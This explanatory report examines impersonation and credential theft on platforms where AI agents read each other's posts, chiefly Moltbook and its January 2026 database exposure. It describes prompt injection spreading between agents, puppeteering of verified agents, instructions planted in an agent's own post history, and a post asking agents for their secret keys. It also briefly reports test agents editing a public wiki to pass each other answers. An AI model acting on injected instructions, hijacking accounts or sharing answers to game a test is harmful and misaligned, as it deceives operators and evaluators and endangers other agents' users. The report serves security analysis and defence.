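# Agent identity as a trust anchor: impersonation and credential theft on platforms where AI agents post to and read from each other

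## Accounts, keys and trust on platforms for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that feeds text to a large language model and acts on the model's output using tools such as a web browser, an inbox or a command line. Since the start of 2026, a few websites have let agents publish posts for one another to read. The best known is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026 and that Meta bought in March.

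Each agent on these platforms posts through an agent account, which has a name and a history of posts. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. A reader agent is any agent that reads a post and may act on it, for example by installing software the post recommends or repeating its claim to others. A reader agent often cannot check the advice in a post, so it relies on the name of the account that published it. Anyone who holds the account's secret key can publish under that name and benefit from whatever trust the account has earned.

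### How an agent reads and posts

Agents read and post through an API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses where a program sends requests and gets data back. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source assistant software that runs continuously on the operator's own computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how one of these agents joins. It installs a set of instruction files from Moltbook and registers with a single API request that requires no credential. A human then verifies the agent by email and with a post on X. From then on, the agent identifies its account by sending an API key, a long secret string, with its requests. This is a bearer key, which means it works for anyone who has a copy.

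The instruction files also make the agent return to Moltbook. One of them contains a line for the agent to add to OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that fires every 30 minutes by default. On each visit, the agent downloads a fresh checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. Within days of the launch, the software developer Willison (2026) warned in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that agents that fetch and follow instructions from one website can be controlled by whoever owns that website or breaks into it.

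In a Columbia University study, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each one about every twenty minutes with a checklist the researchers had written. On each visit, the agent first answers any replies to its posts. It then requests the 25 newest posts, comments on three of them, upvotes what it finds interesting, follows accounts it has upvoted several times, and writes a post if it has something to say. Moltbook may respond to a comment or post with an arithmetic problem in garbled text, which the agent must solve within five minutes; ten failures suspend the account. A correct answer is decent evidence that a language model is involved, but not of whose model it is or who gave it instructions.

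Another forum, 1F916 (the name is the Unicode number of the robot-face emoji), offers posts, comments, votes and karma through an API and has no interface for humans. Rheingold (2026) quoted its front page, where its makers say that there is no login or account and that "the key is the citizen". They also concede that nothing stops a human from posting by hand.

Reading posts is risky for an agent because a language model receives its operator's instructions, its configuration files and the posts it has just fetched as one run of text, with no firm barrier between instructions and content. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Tran (2026) observes in *Lessons from Moltbook* that one bot's output on a forum for agents is the next bot's input. A single planted instruction can therefore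 spread from agent to agent. Tran cites an assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours that flagged 506 injection attacks, with examples that could push an agent into upvoting posts, following accounts or making API calls. The harm can extend beyond the forum, since many of these agents also handled their operators' email and calendars.

Agents do not, however, obey every instruction they read. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files with what the agents did, and found that agents ignored soft guidance such as "upvote good posts" until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. A stranger's post lacks the authority of the platform's own checklist, but it can imitate one. It can also come from an account that the reading agent already trusts, in which case a plain false statement such as "this update is safe" may be enough.

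### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

Suppose a post appears under the name HarborBot. Authentication checks which account sent the post by comparing the key in the request with the platform's records. Authorisation checks what that account may do, such as whether it may post in this community. Attribution establishes which key, software and person produced the post. A platform can authenticate and authorise a post without being able to attribute it, because the key matches whether HarborBot's operator typed the post by hand, a thief sent it using a copy of the key, or the real agent wrote it after reading an injected instruction.

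*SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, warns that a system may authenticate a key or an account without being able to tell whether the action came from the intended agent or who is responsible for it. Attribution needs other kinds of records, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes execution logs among them. When agents share an API key, even their operator cannot tell from the key alone which one acted. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right.

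Legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach the problem through liability in *How to Count AIs*. They use "thin" identification to mean tying every action of an AI to some human principal, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. Moltbook's verification by email and X post is a step in this direction, but it connects a person to an account only once, around the time of registration, and doesn't establish who is writing later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Under its principle of traceable identity, others should be able to trace each action to a particular agent, the party it was acting for and the permission it had, using credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer. A bearer key does not meet this standard, because anyone who has a copy can use it.

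### The account name as a trust anchor

In computer security, a trust anchor is "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed", according to one definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under another definition in the same entry, it is a key that a system trusts because it was built in or delivered by a secure route, not because another trusted party vouched for it. For example, a web browser comes with a list of certificate authorities, organisations that sign statements about which key belongs to which website. The browser trusts these authorities without further checking and relies on their statements to verify websites' keys.

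A reader agent uses an account name as a trust anchor when it reasons, for example, that HarborBot is reliable and this post comes from HarborBot, so the post is reliable. This fits one definition in NIST's *trust* entry, a willingness to act, in expectation of a good outcome, "based on assertions by other parties".

Account names are weaker trust anchors than the certificate authorities that browsers rely on. A certificate authority vouches only for the match between a name and a key, and NIST adds that a trust anchor may come with constraints that limit its scope. An account name has no comparable limits, so a reader agent that has come to rely on HarborBot for news of shipping delays may also rely on it for which software to install. NIST also says the security of the whole procedure depends on the authenticity and integrity of the anchor's certificate. On a forum, the counterpart of that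 certificate is a secret string in a configuration file or in somebody's database.

Moltbook's communities also have owners, votes, ranked feeds and moderators who can pin posts. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that agents therefore see claims alongside visible signs of authority. It is unclear how much these signs help. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, which leaves a reader with little besides the account's name and past posts.

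### Takeover and spoofing

Impersonation means speaking as another party, and an attacker can, in Tran's words, "imitate or hijack". In an account takeover, the attacker obtains the credential and posts under the genuine name, with the account's real history behind it, and authentication succeeds. In spoofing, the attacker has no stolen key and copies the name instead, perhaps by opening a new account called HarborB0t. Authentication succeeds here too, and it correctly identifies the account that is posting, but the reader mistakes that account for another because the names look alike.

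Stolen keys and lookalike accounts need largely different remedies. Revoking a stolen key (declaring it invalid) shuts out the thief, and comparing exact account identifiers exposes a lookalike, but neither measure works against the other threat.

Otsuka and colleagues describe an attack, which they call puppeteering, that neither remedy prevents. An injected instruction takes control of a verified agent mid-session, and the agent then posts from its own account, with valid credentials, on the attacker's orders. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key or copy a name.

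### Four meanings of "agent identity"

An agent's identity can refer to several things, although the phrase "the right agent" implies a single, stable one. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four and argue that conflating them leads to mismatched solutions.

| Level | What it refers to | Typical evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their origin | A model card (the maker's description) or a digital fingerprint of the weights | Until retraining |
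| Configured agent | The system prompt (standing instructions), persona and tools | An agent card or a fingerprint of the system prompt | A session or a task |
| Running process | One particular execution on one machine | A short-lived certificate | Briefly |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has authorised the agent to do for them | An access token | As long as the grant |

Other agents may run on the same model as HarborBot, so the model alone cannot identify it. The configuration distinguishes it better, but Otsuka and colleagues find most of the weaknesses there, because an attacker can inject text into a prompt or steal a credential without touching the model. A process certificate is strong evidence that a trusted program is running, but it doesn't show what the program will do next. Delegated authority differs from the other three because a model, a configured agent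 or a process can each carry it. Its governing rule is that every hand-over from one agent to another must narrow the permissions.

An ordinary account key is not tied to an agent's model, configuration, host machine or permissions. The key still works after the operator changes any or all of these, and it also works for a thief who replaces them all at once.

### How agents differ from human users

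Thieves also take over human accounts, and much of the above would apply to a forum of people. But identity checks on people ultimately depend on a single physical person, in one place, whom others can recognise and, if necessary, sue.

Agents have no body, and anyone with the files can copy them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a copied program, model or API key has no cryptographic mark that distinguishes it from the original, so one identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous instances. Easy copying also helps a single party gain influence through many accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. Arbel and colleagues open with an invented story in which a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies enlist agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's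 network. One AI in the chain had identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody claims it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

An agent's configuration can also change while its account keeps the same name and record. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, agents that ran on the same model and differed only in a personality file, SOUL.md, averaged from 9.3 to 261 words per post or comment and used from about 3 to about 33 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences. This shows how much one text file can affect what an agent writes. It does not show a reliable account becoming unreliable, because these were separate agents and length does not measure accuracy. An operator or an intruder can rewrite the file in a minute, and so can the agent itself if it has permission. More elaborate identity systems have the same problem. According to *Law at the Speed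 of AI* (2026), *decentralised identifiers*, a web standard for identities that do not depend on any one platform, do not verify legal authority to act or ensure that an agent has not been modified since it received its credentials.

HarborBot has no legal standing, so no court can fine it. Arbel and colleagues propose to change this through companies that humans own and AIs run. These companies' acts would count in law only if they bore a secure digital certificate, which could itself be stolen. For now, deterrence depends on attributing an agent's acts to its operator.

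### What a name is worth to a reader

A little arithmetic makes the stakes clearer. Say that a genuine account is right with probability *r*, that an impostor is right with probability *m*, and that an attacker has hijacked the account with probability *h*. A post can be right because the genuine agent wrote it and was right, which has probability (1 − *h*)*r*. Or an impostor wrote it and it was right anyway, which has probability *hm*. Adding the two gives

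P(post is right) = (1 − *h*)*r* + *hm*

The values *r* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.05 are used here only for illustration. If *h* is 0.01, the post is right with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941, and the reader loses almost nothing by trusting the name. If *h* is 0.5, the probability falls to 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

The formula also rearranges to *r* − *h*(*r* − *m*), so with these numbers each percentage point of *h* lowers the reader's chance of being right by 0.9 of a point. A reader that needs to be right nine times in ten can tolerate a hijack probability of at most about 5.6%. Making the genuine agent more accurate helps little once keys have leaked. At *h* = 0.5, even a perfect agent (*r* = 1) would raise the reader's chance of being right to only 0.525.

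A reader can estimate *r* from an account's past posts, but those posts are a poor guide to *h*, and a long record of good advice may even raise *h* by making the key more worth stealing. When a bearer key is stolen, the operator still has a working copy, so true and false posts can appear side by side, and *h* then has to represent the share of posts that the impostor writes. A patient impostor may give good advice for weeks and lie only in the one post that benefits them, and an average would obscure the harm. The risk may also be correlated across accounts. If a platform keeps every account's key in one database, a single leak raises *h* for all of them, so a reader agent that checks a second account for confirmation gains much less than it would from a truly separate source.

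## The Moltbook database exposure of January 2026

Moltbook kept every account's key in one database. For some days at the end of January 2026, anyone with an internet connection could read that database and change much of it. Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker who had already been testing OpenClaw's security, and the cybersecurity company Wiz separately found the vulnerability. Almost everything public about the incident comes from them and the journalists they talked to.

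Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, opened Moltbook on 28 January and said on X that he had not written a line of its code. He described what he wanted and an AI assistant wrote the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Field (2026) reported in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that the site had more than 30,000 agents on Friday 30 January and more than 1.5 million by Monday 2 February.

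### Registration, the claim post and karma

When an agent signed itself up, Moltbook created a record for it that held its API key, a claim token (a secret string for claiming ownership of the account) and a short verification code. The agent then sent its operator a claim link, as Willison recorded from Moltbook's homepage that Friday. To complete the process, the operator had to publish a post on X containing the code. Moltbook then treated the account as verified.

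Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had no way to tell an AI from a human with a script, and no limit on how many accounts one person could create. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes when he tested it. Linking an agent to a human was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly says that a little over 16,000 of the 1.5 million accounts had been verified.

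Accounts also collected karma, the site's reputation score, which was the quickest thing for a reader agent to check. It could be an unreliable guide. The sample record Wiz published belongs to an account with 502,223 karma but 18 followers.

### The account in Grok's name

Before he found the database, O'Reilly had obtained a verified account in the name of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own account on X, where it replies publicly to people who address it. O'Reilly started a Moltbook registration, received the code phrase and, as he showed Field, talked Grok into posting it. Moltbook accepted the post as proof of ownership, so without stealing anything, O'Reilly now held the key to a verified account called Grok-1, linked to the real Grok's profile.

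The check worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that whoever owns an X account decides what it posts. That assumption fails for an account that will publish a stranger's text on request. The post proved only that Grok's account had posted a certain string, not that xAI wanted a Moltbook account or knew about one.

The usual defence against lookalikes would not detect this kind of spoofing, because a careful reader who followed the link from Grok-1 would have arrived at the genuine Grok, with the genuine code in its timeline.

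O'Reilly told Schlicht that there was a vulnerability and offered to help fix it. According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, Schlicht replied that he would "just" give everything to AI and asked O'Reilly to send what he had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI and also contacted xAI. A day passed without another reply, and during that time O'Reilly found a much larger problem.

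### A public key with no rules behind it

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets programs query them over the web. A website built this way usually includes the database's address and a "publishable" key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Wiz notes that this is normal. The publishable key belongs to the website as a whole and only identifies which project a request is for. It is different from the secret API key that each agent uses to post.

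Row-level security is supposed to provide the protection. It consists of rules attached to each table, which the database applies to every row before returning or changing anything. A rule might let everyone read posts but let only HarborBot's operator read the row that holds HarborBot's secrets. Everyone who had loaded the homepage had the publishable key, which gives access to everything if there are no such rules.

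Moltbook had no working access rules on its table of agents. Wiz's researchers found the publishable key in the site's code and used it to ask the database for a few agents' names and secret keys. The database returned the keys, including those of the most popular agents, where a properly configured one would have returned an empty list or an error. The researchers then requested tables that did not exist, and the error messages suggested the names of tables that did. Using these names and a second query interface that describes a database's structure, they mapped the whole database and estimated that about 4.75 million records were exposed. Business Insider covered the break-in in *Researchers hacked Moltbook's database in under 3 minutes* (2026).

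O'Reilly told 404 Media that two database statements would have protected the keys. Even without them, storing only a hash of each key, as many services do, would have limited the damage. A service can use the hash to check a key that an agent presents, but nobody can recover the key from the hash. Moltbook stored the keys themselves, so anyone who could read an agent's record could take over its account.

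### What the records contained

Wiz reports that the database exposed 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. Agents had shared these credentials with each other, assuming the messages were private. A thief could have used them without further access to Moltbook, and fixing Moltbook would not have revoked them.

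News reports gave a different count of email addresses. Carrier Management (2026), for example, reported more than 6,000 belonging to operators. This is probably consistent with Wiz's count, because 29,631 of the addresses Wiz found were in a separate table of people who had signed up for a forthcoming developer product, and the two numbers add up to a little over 35,000.

Wiz counted about 17,000 operators in the database and divided the 1.5 million agents among them to get the best-known figure, 88 agents per person. But if O'Reilly is right that only about 16,000 accounts had completed verification, there was about one verified account per operator, and nearly all the other accounts had no confirmed operator. The average would then be inflated by accounts that people created with registration scripts. These may include accounts from Nagli's own test, if Moltbook had not removed them. The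 figure is therefore good evidence that the headline population was inflated, but poor evidence that a typical person ran 88 agents.

### Three hours of repairs

Wiz published a timeline of its dealings with Moltbook. All times are UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer by direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that the table of agents is open |
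| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, operators and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook closes the tables of private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still modify posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks this write access |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, among them the developer sign-ups and one for identity verifications |
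| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

The last fix came just over three hours after the first message, which was quick for a Saturday night. The secret keys became unreadable at 23:29, but outsiders could still rewrite posts for another 75 minutes. Closing the tables also did not affect copies already made, so a stolen key would have kept working until Moltbook reset every agent's key, which *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) dates to the site's restart on 3 February.

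Neither Wiz nor O'Reilly establishes when the exposure began, but it cannot have lasted more than about four days because the site was no older than that.

### The means of recovery leaked too

Suppose a thief copies HarborBot's key. HarborBot's operator can ask the platform to cancel it and issue another, but the thief can send the same request, so the operator has to show something that the thief lacks. On Moltbook, the claim token and the verification code might have served as that proof, but they were in the same record as the key, so anyone who had read the key had read them too.

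Accounts that nobody had claimed yet were in a worse position. A thief could have used the leaked token and code to claim one first, presumably by posting the code from their own X profile, and Moltbook would then have listed the thief as the operator. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that 1.47 million accounts were open to this. That figure somewhat overstates the harm, because registration scripts must have created many of those accounts, which had no history and no readers who trusted them. But the danger was real for operators who had registered an agent and planned to make the X post later.

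The operator of a verified account could still prove ownership by posting from the linked X profile, which a thief could not do with anything in Moltbook's database. But only about 1% of accounts were verified. Wiz also says the exposure allowed writes to all tables, so an intruder could in principle have changed Moltbook's record of which X profile belonged to which agent, though Wiz does not report trying this. If Moltbook held email addresses for only about 6,000 of its 17,000 operators, it could not fall back on email for most of them.

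### Editing a post without any agent's key

The danger described so far is a stolen credential, which is a familiar problem. With write access, however, an outsider could put text under HarborBot's name without having its key.

An edit made directly in the database skips the key check required for an ordinary post. The altered post still carries its original author's name, and an agent that fetches it sees no sign of the change. Wiz tested this on a live post by replacing the title and text with a short notice that named Nagli and called the change a disclosure test.

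Operators cannot protect against this by keeping their keys safe or replacing them. An operator who had never leaked anything could still find a false recommendation under their agent's name. An intruder could also change the text of old posts while leaving their upvotes and friendly comments in place. Wiz notes that the exposure puts votes and karma scores in doubt as well as posts. The remedy would be a signature that readers can check for themselves, made with a key that the platform never holds.

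O'Reilly described a worse possible attack to Gizmodo. Agents read their own past posts when they reconnect and tend to trust them, so an attacker could plant an instruction in an agent's history and wait for the agent to read it and act on it. O'Reilly assumed the attacker would have the agent's credentials, but an attacker with write access didn't need them. The trust anchor here is the agent's own name, which an agent has less reason to question than almost any other.

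After Moltbook blocked write access, Nagli could no longer restore the post that had been changed in Wiz's test, and Moltbook's team deleted it some hours later. If the site kept earlier versions of posts, nobody used them to restore it.

### Why agreement among accounts stopped being evidence

A cautious reader agent might refuse to rely on any single account and wait until several agree. Against ordinary theft this works very well. Say that each of five accounts has a 1% chance of being in a thief's hands, and that the thefts are independent of one another. The chance that all five are hijacked together is

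0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. Now put the five keys in one database. Whoever gets into it has all of them, so the chance that all five fail together is simply the chance of one breach. If that is also 1%, the joint failure has become a hundred million times likelier. Even if a breach were a one-in-a-million event, joint failure would be ten thousand times likelier than in the independent case.

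The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before to show the effect on a reader. It assumes that genuine accounts are right 95% of the time and make mistakes independently, while a thief uses every account within reach to declare an update safe, whether it is or not. The table shows how many times more likely a unanimous "this is safe" is when the update is safe than when it isn't. A higher number means stronger evidence, and 1 means no evidence.

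| Accounts in agreement | Thefts independent, 1% each | One shared database, 1% chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 255 | 72 |
| 3 | about 4,100 | 85 |
| 5 | about 1,040,000 | 78 |

If accounts are stolen independently, each additional account that agrees multiplies the strength of the evidence by 16. If they are stolen through a shared database, the second account strengthens the evidence a lot, the third adds a little, and further accounts start to weaken it. Five honest accounts will all be right only about 77% of the time, whereas five accounts controlled by one thief always agree, so unanimity becomes slightly suspicious. The strength of the evidence can't exceed 100, because there is always a 1% chance that one person controls every account.

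These numbers are based on a low probability of a breach. On 31 January the database was open, and the only uncertainty was whether anyone had exploited it. A reader who put the chance of that at 50% would get a figure of 1.8 from five unanimous accounts, which is of little use, and a reader who was sure of it would get 1.

The calculation also assumes that five accounts belong to five different operators, which may often have been false on Moltbook. Tran observes that a handful of operators could inflate what looked like an independent population. They could do this with their own keys, so fixing the database doesn't prevent it. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told Nolan that on the new internet "there is no clear identity". A reader agent looking for a second opinion therefore needs a source that is outside the same database and not controlled by the same person, such as an operator's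 own website.

### Demonstrated attacks and the search for malicious ones

Two harmless demonstrations are on record. In one, 404 Media's reporter looked at the list of exposed keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the flaw to update his Moltbook account. This showed that an outsider could take over an account using only publicly exposed data. In the other, Wiz edited a post.

A Moltbook key gives an attacker control of a Moltbook account, but not of the program on the operator's computer. To control that program, the attacker would also need a successful prompt injection, which neither demonstration included. Some descriptions of the danger went further. 404 Media's headline referred to control over any AI agent, and O'Reilly told Field that an attacker might reach a victim's calendar or encrypted messages.

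O'Reilly's example of Andrej Karpathy is closer to what someone could do with a stolen key. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI with 1.9 million followers on X, had an agent on Moltbook, and its key was in the database with all the others. A thief could have published a cryptocurrency scam under that agent's name. O'Reilly expected immediate damage to Karpathy's reputation and a correction that "would never fully catch up".

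There is no reported evidence that anyone did this. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent social network Moltbook left millions of credentials publicly exposed* (2026) states outright that there is no evidence of exploitation before the fix, but it gives no source. Two other items offer at most weak evidence of misuse.

Two spam campaigns flooded Moltbook on 31 January, while the database was still open. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) traced 7,179 posts to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had a single operator. One burst produced 4,999 posts in a minute. The second campaign included text disguised as hidden system instructions, with fake API calls for upvotes and follows. That campaign was certainly hostile, but the two accounts posted under their own names on a site with no rate limit, and nothing in the analysis connects the posts to stolen keys.

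The other is a claim in *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026) that human users staged some of the site's most viral posts by exploiting its vulnerabilities, including one about a secret language for agents. Field's earlier reporting supports a weaker claim. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that two prominent posts about secret communication came from agents whose operators were marketing AI messaging apps. Those operators could have told their own agents what to write without exploiting any vulnerability.

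No misuse of the exposed keys is known, but the evidence is thin. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media mentions anyone checking the access logs, and a thief reading the table of agents would have used the same public key as every visitor to the homepage. A post sent with an agent's copied key would have looked like any other post. Two parties found the hole independently within days, one of them in minutes, so a third may have found it and kept quiet. Keys were also in demand. One of the malicious posts that 10a Labs collected from Moltbook's first seventeen days explicitly asks other agents for their secret API keys.

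## How far a hijacked account's posts can spread

A post that a thief makes from HarborBot's account has no effect until other agents fetch it at one of their regular check-ins. If one of them comments on it or reposts it, the comment or repost is added to the lists of posts that other agents fetch later.

How many agents see a post depends mostly on which feeds and communities it appears in. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), a study of more than 4 million posts from Moltbook's first eight months, describes how the feed can rank posts by votes and how agents can also follow accounts or subscribe to communities. Every new agent starts out in the same five communities. One of them, m/general, held 63.4% of all posts in the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, so a thief can easily find an audience there. But the thief's posts must compete with many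 others. In the same data, 59.6% of posts never got a comment, and 45.8% got neither a comment nor an upvote.

Some of those posts may have had readers who did not react. Moltbook's public data show comments and votes but not reads, so researchers have to infer attention from reactions.

### A few accounts get most of the attention

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one party has everything). For Moltbook's first twelve days, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports a Gini of 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, so posting was spread much more widely than upvotes, which went to very few agents. Other measures are less extreme. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that the top 1% of agents took 29% of all engagement over 30 days, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% received nearly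 half of all incoming interactions.

Posts from accounts with more karma and followers tend to get more attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that karma was the best predictor they measured of whether a post would get a response, with follower count close behind. Authors with more than 1,000 karma averaged 132 comments per post, compared with about five across the dataset (total comments divided by total posts). De Marzo and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.48 between a post's upvotes and its author's karma, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

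This is partly circular, because karma comes from earlier votes. It also doesn't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the writing. A hijacking would come close to separating them, since the name stays the same while the writer changes, but nobody has reported measuring one.

Still, a prominent account looks far more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, provided that the thief chooses well. Karma alone is a bad guide, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between karma and followers, and the account with the most karma had written only four posts. Prominence also fades quickly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) mapped who replied to whom each day and never found more than about nine accounts that stood out. Those accounts changed from day to day, so a thief who waits may find that the stolen account is no longer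 prominent.

An account may also be able to reach the top of the feed without being prominent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days of activity up to 5 February. The four highest-scoring posts had between 585,886 and 730,718 points, although the dataset included only 27,269 agents. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included working code that sent 50 vote requests at once. The study doesn't link the flaw to the high scores, but faked votes would explain them. The highest count in the longer crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues was 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook may have removed the excess later.

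### Replies rarely carry a claim further

Posts spread much further than comments. Holtz (2026) found in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that 93.5% of comments in Moltbook's first three and a half days got no reply. Holtz also describes a hub-and-spoke network, in which busy accounts deal mostly with quiet ones and not with each other. Any two connected agents were on average fewer than three steps apart, but a claim spreads along that path only if agents pass it on at each step, and most conversations stopped after one. A hijacked hub can reach many more agents in that one step than an ordinary account can.

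De Marzo and colleagues are more worried, and warn that misinformation could persist indefinitely on Moltbook and reach the whole population through its hubs. They base this on a mathematical result about epidemics on networks with a few very highly connected members, and didn't trace any false claim through the site. The result assumes that infected members go on to infect others, but Moltbook's shallow threads give some reason to doubt that this happens there.

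Agents could also spread a claim by copying it into new posts. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. But many of the most common duplicates were cryptocurrency advertisements, which may have come from operators' scripts rather than agents repeating what they had read.

Better evidence of copying comes from a small public wiki. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit the wiki and used it to pass each other answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reconstructs what each agent could see before it wrote. A page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing where to write. The number of agents that had already written there mattered much less.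 When the wording on a page conflicted with the wording in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. An agent that wrote first, or while the others were quiet, could set the convention for later agents.

The wiki's usernames were throwaway, so this influence came from being visible rather than from having a trusted name. The study measured which pages, usernames and wording agents chose. It didn't test whether they also copied wrong answers, and there was no log of what they read.

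On Moltbook, by contrast, agents seem hard to influence for long. Li and colleagues found that the 20 posts an agent wrote after commenting on somebody's post were no closer in meaning to that post than the 20 it wrote before. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found that negative posts drew many more replies but that negativity hardly spread from one day to the next. The effect is stronger within a single thread, where *MoltNet* (2026) reports that early hostile posts led to more conflict in the replies.

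These findings are compatible if an agent is strongly affected by the text in front of it but retains little of it afterwards. That would make slow persuasion difficult, but an instruction to install something could still succeed because it has to work only once.

### Counting reads before a key is revoked

Suppose that a hijacked account has *N* followers, that each checks Moltbook every *t* hours, and that Moltbook revokes the stolen key after *T* hours. Suppose also that the followers' check-ins are evenly spread and that every check shows them a post by the thief. Then

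reads = *N* × *T* / *t*

The number of different agents that have read something by the thief is also *N* × *T* / *t*, up to a maximum of *N*. Until 5 February, Moltbook instructed agents to check in every four hours, and after that every 30 minutes. The table's figure of 1,000 followers is only illustrative.

| Key revoked after | Reads, *t* = 4 | Agents reached, *t* = 4 | Reads, *t* = 0.5 | Agents reached, *t* = 0.5 |
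|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 250 | 250 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 24 hours | 6,000 | 1,000 | 48,000 | 1,000 |
| 72 hours | 18,000 | 1,000 | 144,000 | 1,000 |

The shorter interval multiplies the reads by eight, but its worst effect is in the first row, where every follower reads the hijacked account's posts even if the key is revoked within an hour. On the old schedule, three quarters of them would not have. The keys exposed in January stopped working on 3 February, when the slower schedule still applied, so the 72-hour row with *t* = 4 most closely shows what a thief could have done with one.

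These are upper limits, and the actual reach is probably well below them. Many followers will have stopped checking the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had gone silent before the last two days of their crawl. If the same were true of this account's followers, only 73 of every 1,000 would still be reading. Posts also lose most of their audience within a day. De Marzo and colleagues found that a typical post had received about 99% of its 72-hour upvotes after 24 hours, so a thief would have to keep posting to reach the larger totals.

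An agent that reads only the newest posts could easily miss the thief's post. In the week before 25 February, Moltbook received 12,176 posts a day. At that rate, a post stays among the newest 25, the number the Columbia researchers' agents requested, for about three minutes. An agent that checks every four hours has a 1.2% chance of seeing it, rising to 10% if it checks every half hour. Votes and followers therefore matter a lot to a thief, because they can keep a post in view for longer.

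Revoking the key stops new posts, but it doesn't delete the old ones or remove them from the memory of agents that saved them. Tran mentions injected instructions that agents store and act on later, when it is harder to tell where they came from.

### Moltbook's own files reach further than any account

Moltbook itself reaches more agents than any account does. Every agent with the standard installation fetches Moltbook's checklist, heartbeat.md, at each check-in, so the checklist's reach doesn't depend on votes or followers.

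Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure how much Moltbook's three instruction files control. They collected 41 copies of the files, dated from 30 January to 5 March, from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They found six changes between consecutive copies and treated each as a before-and-after test.

| Date | Change | What followed | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | An influx of new agents may have hidden it |
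| 5 February | Check-in every 30 minutes, not every 4 hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% | The number of posts soared |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent | The server may have enforced the caps |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day | Total volume fell too |
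| 25 February | Puzzles before posts appear, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day | Two changes at once |
| About 1 March | New checklist that discourages needless posting | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day | Four days of data, just after a surge |

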